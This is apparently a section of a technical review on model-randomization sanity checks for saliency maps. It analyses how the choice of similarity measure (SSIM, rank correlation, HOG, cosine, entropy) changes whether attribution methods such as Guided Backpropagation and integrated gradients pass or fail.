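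The dependence on borders also matters when two maps come from different segmentations. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME and LIME-G, a variant that fills the removed areas with a generative model's output instead of grey, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It ran each method once with 50 superpixels and once with 150, then compared each pair of maps by SSIM, HOG similarity and rank correlation. LIME-G's pairs were more similar. The paper reports a margin of about 200% for SSIM and rank correlation but gives none for HOG. A smaller margin for HOG would make sense, because the borders change in the same way for both methods.

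If the segmentation stays fixed, a tester can compare region scores directly instead of comparing pixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how consistent LIME is over repeated runs by computing the Spearman correlation between the lists of region scores. The same comparison would work for a randomization test. Region borders would have no influence, and a large patch of sky would count no more than a small patch of fur. With 80 regions, the correlation between unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a tester could conclude little from a single image but could detect a fairly weak similarity by averaging over several hundred images.

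## Noisy maps and what a low similarity score shows

Two maps of random numbers have low similarity, which counts in a method's favour in the randomization test, although neither map explains anything. Binder and colleagues argue that noisy methods therefore do better on the test than they should, whether the tester uses SSIM, rank correlation or squared differences.

Binder and colleagues began their argument with two rankings that disagreed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, cascading randomization with SSIM ranked the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients ahead of Guided Backpropagation, as in 2018. They then ranked the methods by occlusion. In each photograph they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average scores, one after another, and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. The probability should fall fast if the map highlights what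 the prediction depends on. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation clearly beat the three gradient methods.

Occlusion can mislead too. Binder and colleagues concede that it gives the network partly implausible images and that the result depends on how the tester alters them. Blurring also removes edges, so a map that only traces edges might do well, and their comparison does not include a plain edge detector. Noise is still a plausible explanation for the disagreement, since earlier work found that the gradients of deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise.

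### Why random noise gets the best score

Take the same window in a trained and a randomized map, and hold the average and variance of each fixed. SSIM then depends only on the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$. If the covariance can be zero or positive but not negative, the size of SSIM is smallest at $\sigma_{ab}=0$, where

$$|\mathrm{SSIM}| = |l|\,\frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2} \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2},$$

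because the luminance factor $l$ is never larger than 1 in size. Independent noise has zero covariance, so it attains this minimum. Rescaling the maps doesn't rescue the test, since a zero covariance stays zero when the tester divides each map by a constant.

The proof uses expected values in the formula, but in a real window of 25 pixels, two noise maps have some covariance by chance. If both maps have a standard deviation of 0.2 and $L=2$, the absolute SSIM of a single window averages about 0.1, which is above the bound of 0.04. Positive and negative values mostly cancel when SSIM is averaged over the whole map, so the conclusion still holds for the average that papers report.

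For Spearman rank correlation the proof is shorter. The coefficient is the covariance of the ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations, so if that covariance can't be negative, the lowest possible value is 0, which is what unrelated maps get. Binder and colleagues add that the ranks have a non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do, but this isn't true in general, so the proof has to assume it for the ranks themselves. For example, give six pixels the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100 in one map and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6 in the other. The Pearson correlation is 0.63, because the sixth pixel has the highest score in both maps, but the rank correlation is −0.14.

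The third theorem concerns the mean squared error, where a tester counts a large value as good. After dividing each map by its root mean square, the expected error between maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$2 - 2\,\frac{\sigma_{AB}+\mu_A\mu_B}{\sqrt{E[A^2]\,E[B^2]}} ,$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average scores. With a non-negative covariance, the largest value is again at $\sigma_{AB}=0$, and it equals 2 if either average is zero. Binder and colleagues therefore suspect noise behind the values close to 2 that they measured for the gradient and integrated gradients. Without the division things get worse, because the error then also grows with the variance of the maps. The theorems leave out HOG similarity, but two unrelated noise maps score close to 0 there as well.

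### When the covariance is negative

Signed maps can violate the premise. Suppose randomization turns a map into its negative. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 and the mean squared error is 4, while noise gives 0 and 2. If lower similarity were always better, the ideal method would be one whose map keeps every highlighted pixel and reverses its sign under randomization, a conclusion nobody would accept.

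Symmetric output weights already bring the average signed correlation of the gradient and integrated gradients to zero, so noise isn't needed to explain the low scores of their signed maps in 2018. Noise matters more for SSIM and for absolute maps.

Absolute-value maps can also have a negative covariance, for example if the trained model's map highlights the left half of a photograph and the randomized model's map highlights the right half. But two maps of the same photograph usually share some outlines, so a positive covariance seems more typical.

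Some published scores are negative. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains distances between embeddings, the vectors in which a network encodes its inputs. Nine of its 27 rank correlations after randomization are negative, and the lowest is −0.24. These negative scores don't refute the premise, which concerns the expected covariance. If the expected covariance is zero, about half of measured scores will be negative by chance.

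Without the premise, noise is no longer the best possible map, but it still scores close to zero, as Binder and colleagues point out. If the tester judges a score by its absolute value, the premise is unnecessary, because no absolute value is below zero. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), for example, randomizes ten layers and defines degradation as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, so two unrelated random maps score close to the maximum of 1.

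### Two equally sensitive methods, one of them noisy

The theorems describe pure noise, whereas real maps presumably mix noise with something informative. Charles Spearman, who devised the rank correlation, also worked out in 1904 what noise does to a correlation. Write the trained map as $A = S_A + N_A$ and the randomized map as $B = S_B + N_B$, where the noise terms $N$ are unrelated to each other and to the noise-free parts $S$. The reliability $R$ of a map is the share of its variance that comes from $S$. Noise adds to the variances but not to the covariance, so

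$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{noise-free}}\,\sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation and a fair approximation for rank correlation. In these invented examples, both maps of a method have the same reliability.

| Method | Noise-free similarity | Reliability | Observed similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
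| Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Randomizing the weights changes the noise-free maps of P and Q equally, but P appears far more sensitive to the weights. The similarity scores also rank X and Y in the wrong order, since X gets the lower similarity even though its noise-free map hardly changes and Y's changes a lot.

Published results weakly support this effect. *Hidden Monotonicity* tested twelve variants of its new methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, on VGG-16. For each variant, it reports how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, and the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomizing the last three layers. Across variants, the correlation between instability and similarity after randomization is −0.46 (rank correlation), so unstable maps tended to have lower similarity, as the formula predicts. Twelve variants are too few to rule out chance, and measuring similarity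 with SSIM instead gives a correlation of 0.14.

In principle, dividing the measured similarity by the reliability corrects for the noise, since 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of language models, corrects its correlations this way, with a separate reliability estimate for each statistic. For saliency maps, the correction would be sensitive to errors in the reliability estimate. If the tester estimated P's reliability as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the corrected similarity would be 0.9 instead of 0.6.

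It's also unclear what to count as noise. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that gradient maps fluctuate considerably with the randomness of training, such as the network's starting weights. Maps from Grad-CAM, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also fluctuate, by varying amounts, which fits the idea that methods differ in reliability. But two separately trained networks are different functions, so part of the difference between their maps may be correct.

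The same network and image always give the same gradient map, and the noise in it depends on the weights, so the randomization test correctly detects that dependence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether such noise "encodes real features of the learned model" or comes from the limits of the method. If it does encode real features, the gradient's low similarity score is correct, and a reliability of 0.3 wrongly describes the gradient.

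A program that ignored the network and filled its map with fresh random numbers would get an equally low similarity score. Running it twice on the trained network would reveal the problem, because the two maps would be unrelated, whereas two gradient maps would be identical.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the image

Hedström and colleagues tested the effect of noise in the maps by reducing it. They made 50 noisy copies of each image, averaged each method's maps over the copies, separately for the trained and the randomized network, and computed SSIM between the two averages. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and seven methods, and randomized the layers from the bottom up.

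SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation and for a variant of relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions. The largest gap between methods during randomization shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Binder and colleagues would predict a change in this direction.

The measured gaps shrank by only about a tenth, much less than they would have if the noise in the 50 copies were independent. With independent noise, averaging would raise a reliability of 0.3 to $50\times0.3/(1+49\times0.3) = 0.96$. P and Q would then score 0.57 and 0.60, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.36 to 0.03. Most of the measured gap may be a real difference between methods. Alternatively, the noise may be similar in all the copies, because they are nearly the same image, so averaging leaves much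 of it in place. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the rise in SSIM may also come from averaging absolute values rather than from shared content. Hedström and colleagues use absolute values for SmoothGrad and for the absolute gradient. The average of 50 absolute noise values is nearly the same at every pixel, and two nearly flat maps score as similar under SSIM. For pure Gaussian noise scaled by its root mean square, with $L=2$, the SSIM of unrelated maps goes from under 0.01 to about 0.14 if the software takes absolute values before averaging. This can't explain the rise for the signed gradient, since averaged signed noise is still noise around zero. There, averaging probably uncovered structure that the trained and randomized maps share.

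Averaging signed gradient maps over noisy copies of the input produces a SmoothGrad map, so the averaged test of the gradient amounts to the ordinary test of SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, and that removing it first may give results that don't represent the maps people use. The averaged test also requires at least 50 times as many maps, and the tester has to choose a noise level, which may not be possible for data such as climate records.

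### Measuring entropy instead of similarity

The second variant from Hedström and colleagues doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i ,\qquad q = \frac{H_{\text{randomized}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}} .$$

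Entropy is low if most scores fall into a few bins and reaches its maximum, $\ln 100 = 4.61$, if they spread evenly over all 100. The reasoning is that a fully randomized network contains no learned information, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered than the trained network's map, and $q$ should be positive.

This removes the advantage of pure noise, because a map of uniform random numbers has nearly the maximum entropy for both networks, so $q$ is about 0. In the experiments, the random control did consistently worse than under the original test, though relevance propagation with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked slightly below the control. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. No method ranked best on every task.

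Positive and negative scores fall into different bins, so there is no need to discard signs. However, negating a map mirrors its histogram and leaves the entropy unchanged. Moving the scores to other pixels doesn't change the histogram at all. A method whose map reverses its signs or moves the same scores to a completely different part of the photograph therefore gets $q = 0$, the same as a method whose map doesn't change.

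Hedström and colleagues say an advantage of the histogram is that it normalizes the scores implicitly. But if the bins evenly divide the range from the lowest to the highest score, extreme pixels become a problem again. A map of 89,401 Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 runs from about −4.5 to 4.5 and has an entropy of about 3.8. Raising one pixel to 50 makes each bin six times as wide, and the entropy drops to about 2.0. If the trained map has such a pixel and the randomized map doesn't, $q$ is about 0.9, even if the maps are otherwise the same.

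They caution that the scores may vary with the task, for instance with the size of the object in the photograph, and that the number of bins must also be chosen. They settled on 100 by trial, after standard rules gave inconsistent results.

They also benchmarked the three tests on 16 combinations of data, network and methods, checking whether each test's scores and rankings stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. Each variant beat the original test in 12 of the 16 combinations, often by less than a standard deviation. This is modest evidence that the variants are more reliable, but it is not evidence that the variants' rankings are correct.

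### A yes-or-no test

Adebayo and colleagues presented their paper as a step toward rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Binder and colleagues accept its core premise, that changing a network's weights should change its predictions and therefore its maps. They think the similarity score can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but can't rank methods. In their preprint they object to ranking methods that pass the test, and in the conference version they object to using the score to distinguish between methods at all.

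On that reading much of the dispute disappears, because Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested changed to some degree and so passed. Passing then gives very little information, since Guided Backpropagation passes too. A more demanding test needs a threshold, and with a threshold noise affects the verdict again. With any threshold between 0.18 and 0.54, P would pass and Q would fail, although both depend equally on the weights.

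A failed check is still more informative than a passed one. Under the attenuation formula, noise can only move a correlation toward zero, so an observed similarity of 0.9 means the noise-free similarity is at least 0.9, while an observed 0.18 is compatible with any noise-free value from 0.18 to 1. Noise therefore can't explain a high score, but shared zeros can, and some similarity should remain after partial randomization anyway.

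Later papers often cite the objection but still treat the scores as graded measurements. *Hidden Monotonicity* mentions the shortcomings that Binder and colleagues found and calls the test complementary, but still takes lower similarity as a sign of stronger dependence on the learned weights. *Unifying VXAI* cites the same critique and still lists the test as a measure of fidelity.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a score of 0.051 for its own method, Ra-NEM, and concludes that the maps depend on the model and don't merely segment the object. The score alone wouldn't rule out noise, but Ra-NEM's maps were also the most stable of those tested when the input changed slightly, so noise is an unlikely explanation. In *GNN-VIEW*, the randomized models' maps resemble one another more than they resemble the trained model's, which wouldn't happen if the maps were only noise.

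Binder and colleagues also warn that tuning a saliency method to do well on this test may lead to a noisier one. The same bias would work against methods designed to be stable. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) change how integrated gradients weights the gradients along its path, and report maps about 47 times as stable under small input changes as those of the next-best method. If these maps depend on the model's weights exactly as much as those from standard integrated gradients, the attenuation formula predicts a higher similarity after randomization, and so a worse test result.

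## Published tests in which the verdict depends on the measure

The measures already gave conflicting results in the 2018 paper. Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test on Inception v3 and on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. They trained the small networks on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes, and published the similarity scores as curves.

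### The 2018 results, measure by measure

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and every measure. Their maps hardly changed even when no trained weights remained. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps before and after full randomization are virtually indistinguishable by eye. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. A partial copy of the input keeps its pixel ranks and edges whatever the weights are, so the choice of measure hardly matters.

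On Inception v3, the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps stayed similar to the original maps by absolute Spearman, SSIM and HOG, but their signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began. Symmetry explains the zero signed correlation, and the input multiplier that both methods share explains the high absolute correlation.

Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM and the gradient among the methods that pass. In their SSIM chart, however, Grad-CAM's curve is at the top with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so a reader who saw only that chart would conclude that all three fail. Grad-CAM probably scores high because its coarse grid leaves the enlarged maps faint enough for SSIM's constants to raise the score.

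Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. This setting is fairer to signed correlation because, if only a lower layer is random, the output weights are still trained and symmetry no longer forces the average to zero. The results agreed with those of the cascade. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost unchanged, and the structure of the input remained visible in the maps of integrated gradients and gradient times input.

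In the label test, the networks trained on shuffled labels classified more than 95% of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of the network trained on the true labels, and their Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs changed but the shape of the digit remained visible.

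The verdict on these last two methods again depends on the signs, but here the signed score is more useful. On MNIST, shared zeros keep the absolute correlation close to 1, but they do not keep the signed correlation high. The signed correlation is also better evidence here than in the parameter test, because both networks have trained output weights, so its average is not forced to zero.

### Removing the input multiplier

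If the input multiplier keeps the maps similar after randomization, removing it should lower the similarity. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this on an Inception network by comparing standard integrated gradients with a version that omits the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. Without the multiplier, SSIM was almost half that of the standard version, and the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on.

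The multiplier matters a great deal under SSIM but not at all under signed rank correlation, which symmetry brings to about zero for both versions. Some of the extra similarity under SSIM presumably comes from the outlines that a viewer recognizes. But the multiplier also makes dark areas of the photograph faint in both maps, and it produces more extreme scores, so scaling by the maximum makes everything else fainter too. Both effects raise SSIM between unrelated maps. The halving shows that the multiplier raises SSIM, but not how much of the rise comes from recognizable structure.

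They ran the same comparison on BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The median rank correlation was again close to zero, but the correlations varied more than they did for images, as expected when there are fewer scores to compare. The rank correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for a sentence of seven words and 0.003 for the 89,401 pixels of an Inception v3 image. A single sentence can therefore look like a clear pass or failure by chance.

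### Signed and absolute correlation side by side

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, plotted both versions of the rank correlation for ResNet-50, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, to test their own method, PruneGrad. For each image, PruneGrad removes the roughly 70% of neurons that contribute least to the prediction and computes the gradient of the remaining network.

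In their reading of the two charts, the plain gradient and PruneGrad are the most sensitive methods. Guided Backpropagation fails, and so does RectGrad, a stricter variant that passes a gradient back only where the gradient times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold.

The signed chart was almost bound to show a correlation near zero for PruneGrad. The method ranks neurons by the absolute value of gradient times activation. Reversing the sign of every output weight does not change these values, so the method removes the same neurons and returns the exact negative of the map. Khakzar and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes the average signed correlation zero by symmetry, so only the absolute chart tests PruneGrad.

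They also found that Grad-CAM maps stay more similar than gradient maps, and they attribute this to interpolation, the enlargement of a coarse map to the size of the image. Interpolation would explain a high SSIM but not a high rank correlation, because enlarging two unrelated 7 by 7 grids leaves their expected correlation at zero. It only makes individual results scatter more, with a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{48}$, or 0.14. If the average stays well above zero over 1,000 images, the coarse cells probably still agree, perhaps because the ReLU sets the same cells to zero in both maps.

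### A map that may change only in size

*Hidden Monotonicity* contains the sharpest disagreement between measures within one table. The paper splits a trained ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights whose difference equals the original, and uses this split to define three saliency methods: SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. For the sanity check, it replaces the weights of VGG-16's last three layers with Gaussian noise and averages each similarity score over a test set of 566 photographs. The table below gives ranges where the paper tested several variants of a method.

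| Method | HOG | Signed Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM (6 variants) | 0.72–0.80 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.15–0.32 |
| SplitGrad (6 variants) | 0.68–0.80 | 0.15–0.71 | 0.09–0.31 |
| SplitLRP (4 variants) | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |

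DeepLIFT passes back differences between a unit's activation and its activation for a baseline input. Deconvolution is a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation. The paper's table marks high values as better, although its text treats low similarity as a sign that a method depends on the weights.

SplitLRP fails completely by HOG and Spearman, yet by SSIM it looks more sensitive than integrated gradients. A change of scale would produce exactly this. Suppose randomization multiplies every score in a map by 0.4. The ranks stay the same and so do the HOG descriptors, so both measures give 1. SSIM's luminance and pattern factors, ignoring the constants, both become

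$$\frac{2\times 0.4}{1+0.4^2} = 0.69,$$

and their product is 0.48, which is inside SplitLRP's range. A new scale is also what one would expect, because SplitLRP's scores add up to the output of one of the two networks, and new weights change that output. This explanation assumes that the maps kept their original scale in the comparison, or that some unstable extreme value set it. Dividing each map by its root mean square first would settle the matter: if only the scale changed, SSIM would rise to almost 1.

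If that is right, the SSIM score is not evidence for SplitLRP, since every pixel keeps its share of the total. *Hidden Monotonicity* also concludes that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive to the weights, and explains that the non-negative weights make gradients so large that the last layers hardly matter.

The paper's claim that SplitCAM and SplitGrad are less similar after randomization than all the baselines, "particularly in Spearman and SSIM", is less well supported. It is true of all 12 variants by SSIM. By signed Spearman, however, 11 of the 12 are more similar than integrated gradients, and by HOG all 12 are more similar than six of the eight baselines. Over the 24 configurations in the full table, the rank correlation between HOG similarity and SSIM is −0.15, so their rankings are almost unrelated.

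SplitCAM combines its gradients with activations from layers that the test left trained, so some outlines should survive. HOG detects these outlines even if they change from bright to dark, but such changes affect SSIM. Integrated gradients shows the opposite pattern, with low HOG similarity and fairly high SSIM. This suggests faint windows, because faint noise lowers HOG similarity but raises SSIM. If whole patches had only reversed sign, HOG similarity would have stayed high.

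The gradient's position is also odd. Its signed Spearman correlation of 0.416 is four times that of integrated gradients, although both should average about zero by symmetry. The paper's baselines used the default settings of the Captum library, whose gradient function returns absolute values unless the user turns this off. The gradient's "signed" correlation was therefore probably computed on absolute values, which would explain the difference.

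### Flat maps, outliers and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of two maps' scores by the product of the maps' lengths. Unlike Pearson correlation, it doesn't subtract the averages first. If two unrelated maps have the same average $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected cosine is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Two nearly flat positive maps thus have a cosine near 1 even if they are unrelated. *qZACH-ViT* computed four measures for six methods on 28 images after full randomization. The last column below, calculated from the formula, shows how much the scores would have to vary, relative to their average, for unrelated maps to reach the reported cosine.

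| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth | Implied $\sigma/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.03 |
| qZACH's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.20 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.30 |
| Attention Rollout-ZT | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.77 |

RISE covers random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the network's output when that pixel is visible. Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. Flatness alone could explain the cosine in the first three rows. The other columns support that explanation, although the overlap for Token Grad-CAM is almost twice the chance level of 0.10.

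Of the six methods tested in *qZACH-ViT*, integrated gradients changes the most by cosine similarity and by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. But its overlap of 0.225 is the second highest and more than twice chance, so the region that a user would look at first is fairly stable. *qZACH-ViT* nevertheless describes integrated gradients as the most clearly parameter-sensitive method under all four measures.

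Pearson correlation avoids the problem with flat maps but is sensitive to large scores. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, compared it with rank correlation, both in absolute form. They used a transformer they had designed so that each logit is a sum of contributions from image patches, and the saliency map displays these contributions. When they randomized the classifier layer, the rank correlation dropped more steeply than the Pearson correlation, which stayed higher but below 0.5. Both levelled off as more layers became random, and Jeanneret and colleagues count this as a pass.

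The gap between the two curves may come from attention. In this network, an attention weight scales each patch's contribution and doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. After the tester randomizes the classifier, each absolute score is roughly an attention weight times a random number, much as integrated gradients is the input times a random number. If the attention weights follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to their mean, and the random numbers are Gaussian, the Pearson correlation between two such absolute maps is 0.47, and the logarithmic approximation for the rank correlation gives 0.36. These values are close enough to the described pattern to make this explanation plausible, but the calculation ignores the network's summing over many layers and attention heads.

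In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) the measures agree. The paper introduces SEAMS, which looks for a soft mask over the pixels that are sufficient to preserve the network's output. On 100 ImageNet photographs, full randomization left a Pearson correlation of 0.278 and a cosine of 0.357 between the old and new masks. The regions above half strength had an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of only 0.042. Cosine and Pearson can be this close only if the average score is small compared with the spread. If both masks have the same average and spread, the average is about a third of the standard deviation. The masks therefore aren't flat, and their average inflates cosine only a little. The correlation is still above zero, and its standard deviation over images was only 0.059, so something in the photographs or the procedure keeps the masks slightly alike.

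### Similar maps from different calculations

All the measures so far compare finished maps. *Playing the network backward* compares the calculations that produced them. It treats attribution as a random walk that starts at the output and moves back through the network one layer at a time, choosing among a unit's inputs by rules that depend on the method. The map records, with signs, how much weight arrives at each pixel. If $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of a path $\zeta$ in two networks, the Hellinger distance between the calculations is

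$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}\,.$$

It is 0 if the path probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common. One backward pass is enough to compute it.

This can separate two networks with the same map. For example, two pixels connect to the output through hidden units $a$ and $b$. Network A sends 45% of its walks through $a$ to each pixel and 5% through $b$ to each pixel, and network B does the reverse. Both maps give each pixel 0.5. The sum in the formula is $4\sqrt{0.45\times0.05} = 0.6$, so $H = \sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$.

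The distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomized and levelled off near its value for fully random networks. This value is below 1 because some walks in both networks stop early at inactive units. Among walks that reach the pixels, the distance is close to 1. The maps stayed more similar than the calculations did. On ViT-B/16, relevance propagation with separate weights for positive and negative contributions (the αβ-rule) had an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.454, the highest of all methods, and a HOG similarity of 0.469. For the ε-rule on VGG-16, the two values were 0.341 and 0.457. Images with more similar maps did not tend to have more similar calculations, since the rank correlation between the two quantities was at most 0.19 in absolute value.

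The choice between Spearman and HOG matters here as well.

*Playing the network backward* concludes that the maps still fail, and that the distance shows where the information gets lost, between the calculation and the picture. This seems right as far as it goes, but a large distance is easy to get. The sum in the formula builds up as a product over layers, so if two networks overlapped by 0.9 at each of 16 layers, the overall overlap would be $0.9^{16} = 0.19$ and the distance 0.90. The distance also depends on which hidden units the walks pass through. Shuffling the units within each layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's outputs and saliency maps unchanged, but most walks then pass through different units and the distance can be close to 1. So a large distance doesn't establish that the explanation should have changed.

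### Which verdicts hold

None of these studies sets a numerical threshold. The verdicts below follow each study's own interpretation of its result on a measure where it gives one, and are otherwise based on the size of the score.

| Source | Method and network | Measure | Signs | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Guided Backpropagation, Inception v3 | Spearman, SSIM, HOG | Signed; Spearman also absolute | Hardly changes | Fail |
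| Khakzar and colleagues | Guided Backpropagation, ResNet-50 | Spearman | Signed and absolute | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Integrated gradients, Inception v3 | Spearman | Signed | About 0 | Pass |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Integrated gradients, Inception v3 | Spearman | Absolute | Stays similar | Fail |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Integrated gradients, Inception v3 | SSIM, HOG | Signed | Stays similar | Fail |
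| Adebayo and colleagues | Grad-CAM, Inception v3 | SSIM | No negative scores | Level with Guided Backpropagation | Fail, but pass overall |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | HOG, Spearman | Signed | 0.303, 0.102 | Pass |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | SSIM | Signed | 0.584 | Fail |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | SplitLRP, VGG-16 | HOG, Spearman | Signed | 0.99–1.00 | Fail |
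| *Hidden Monotonicity* | SplitLRP, VGG-16 | SSIM | Signed | 0.45–0.56 | Unclear |
| *qZACH-ViT* | RISE, vision transformer | Cosine | No negative scores | 0.999 | Fail |
| *qZACH-ViT* | RISE, vision transformer | Rank correlation | No negative scores | −0.076 | Pass |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | Patch contributions, their own transformer | Rank and Pearson | Absolute | Below 0.5 | Pass |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?* | SEAMS, ImageNet classifier | Pearson, cosine, overlap | No negative scores | 0.278, 0.357, 0.042 | Pass |
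| *Playing the network backward* | αβ-rule, ViT-B/16 | Spearman | Absolute | 0.454 | Fail |
| *Playing the network backward* | αβ-rule, ViT-B/16 | Hellinger distance between calculations | Not applicable | Near the value for random networks | Pass |

Guided Backpropagation is the only method here that fails under every measure in more than one study. SplitLRP probably belongs with it, if a change of scale explains its SSIM. The verdict on integrated gradients changes with the measure in both studies where it appears in the table, and it also varies across fields. In *GNN-VIEW*, which uses Pearson correlation on a model of the Earth system, integrated gradients and gradient times input both do well, for randomly chosen forecasts and for those with the largest errors. The patch contributions and SEAMS are the two methods that pass under every reported measure, but so far they have been tested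 only with measures their inventors chose, which did not include SSIM or HOG.

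## Reference levels and a procedure for a fair comparison

*Playing the network backward* treats an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 as a failure, while Jeanneret and colleagues count absolute correlations a little below 0.5 as a pass. Both could be right, because 0.45 is high if two unrelated maps of the same photograph normally correlate at 0.1, and low if they normally correlate at 0.6. Interpreting a similarity score therefore requires a reference level, which is the score expected from a comparison whose answer is already known.

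### The 2018 calibration

Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their four measures in an appendix. They compared each of the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with a mask of random Gaussian numbers. They also compared random masks with each other.

| Comparison | Signed Spearman | Absolute Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, Gaussian mask | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
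| Integrated gradients map, Gaussian mask | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient times input map, Gaussian mask | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Two Gaussian masks | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Two uniform masks | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.0008 |

Every score is within 0.005 of zero except the HOG similarity of two uniform masks. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the exception, but it follows from how HOG sorts directions. Differences between independent Gaussian numbers point in all directions equally often, but differences between uniform numbers slightly favour the diagonals. In every cell of a uniform mask, the two bins that contain the diagonals therefore hold on average about 9% more than the average bin. Two uniform masks share this pattern, which makes up about 7% of the variance in the descriptor with scikit-image's default settings. The rest is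 independent noise, so the expected similarity is about 0.07.

The calibration shows that the measures don't give high scores to maps that have nothing in common. But a trained map and a randomized map always share something, because the same method computed them for the same image. Depending on the method, they share the input multiplier, the superpixels or the edges in the photograph. A random mask has none of these, so it scores near zero against almost any map.

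On MNIST, multiplying the same digit by two random vectors gives two products that contain nothing a network learned. Sundararajan and Taly measured an absolute rank correlation of 0.424 between such products on the stroke pixels, and it rises to 0.99 when all pixels are counted.

### Floors and ceilings

A tester needs a floor, the score to expect when randomization has changed everything it can, and a ceiling, the score to expect when nothing has changed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the score of the input times a random vector is a good floor, because these methods would return such a product if the gradients were pure noise.

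Methods without an input multiplier need a different floor, which the tester can get by randomizing the network twice, independently, and comparing the two maps. This floor also includes similarity that comes from the architecture, such as the outlines that a convolutional network produces even with random filters.

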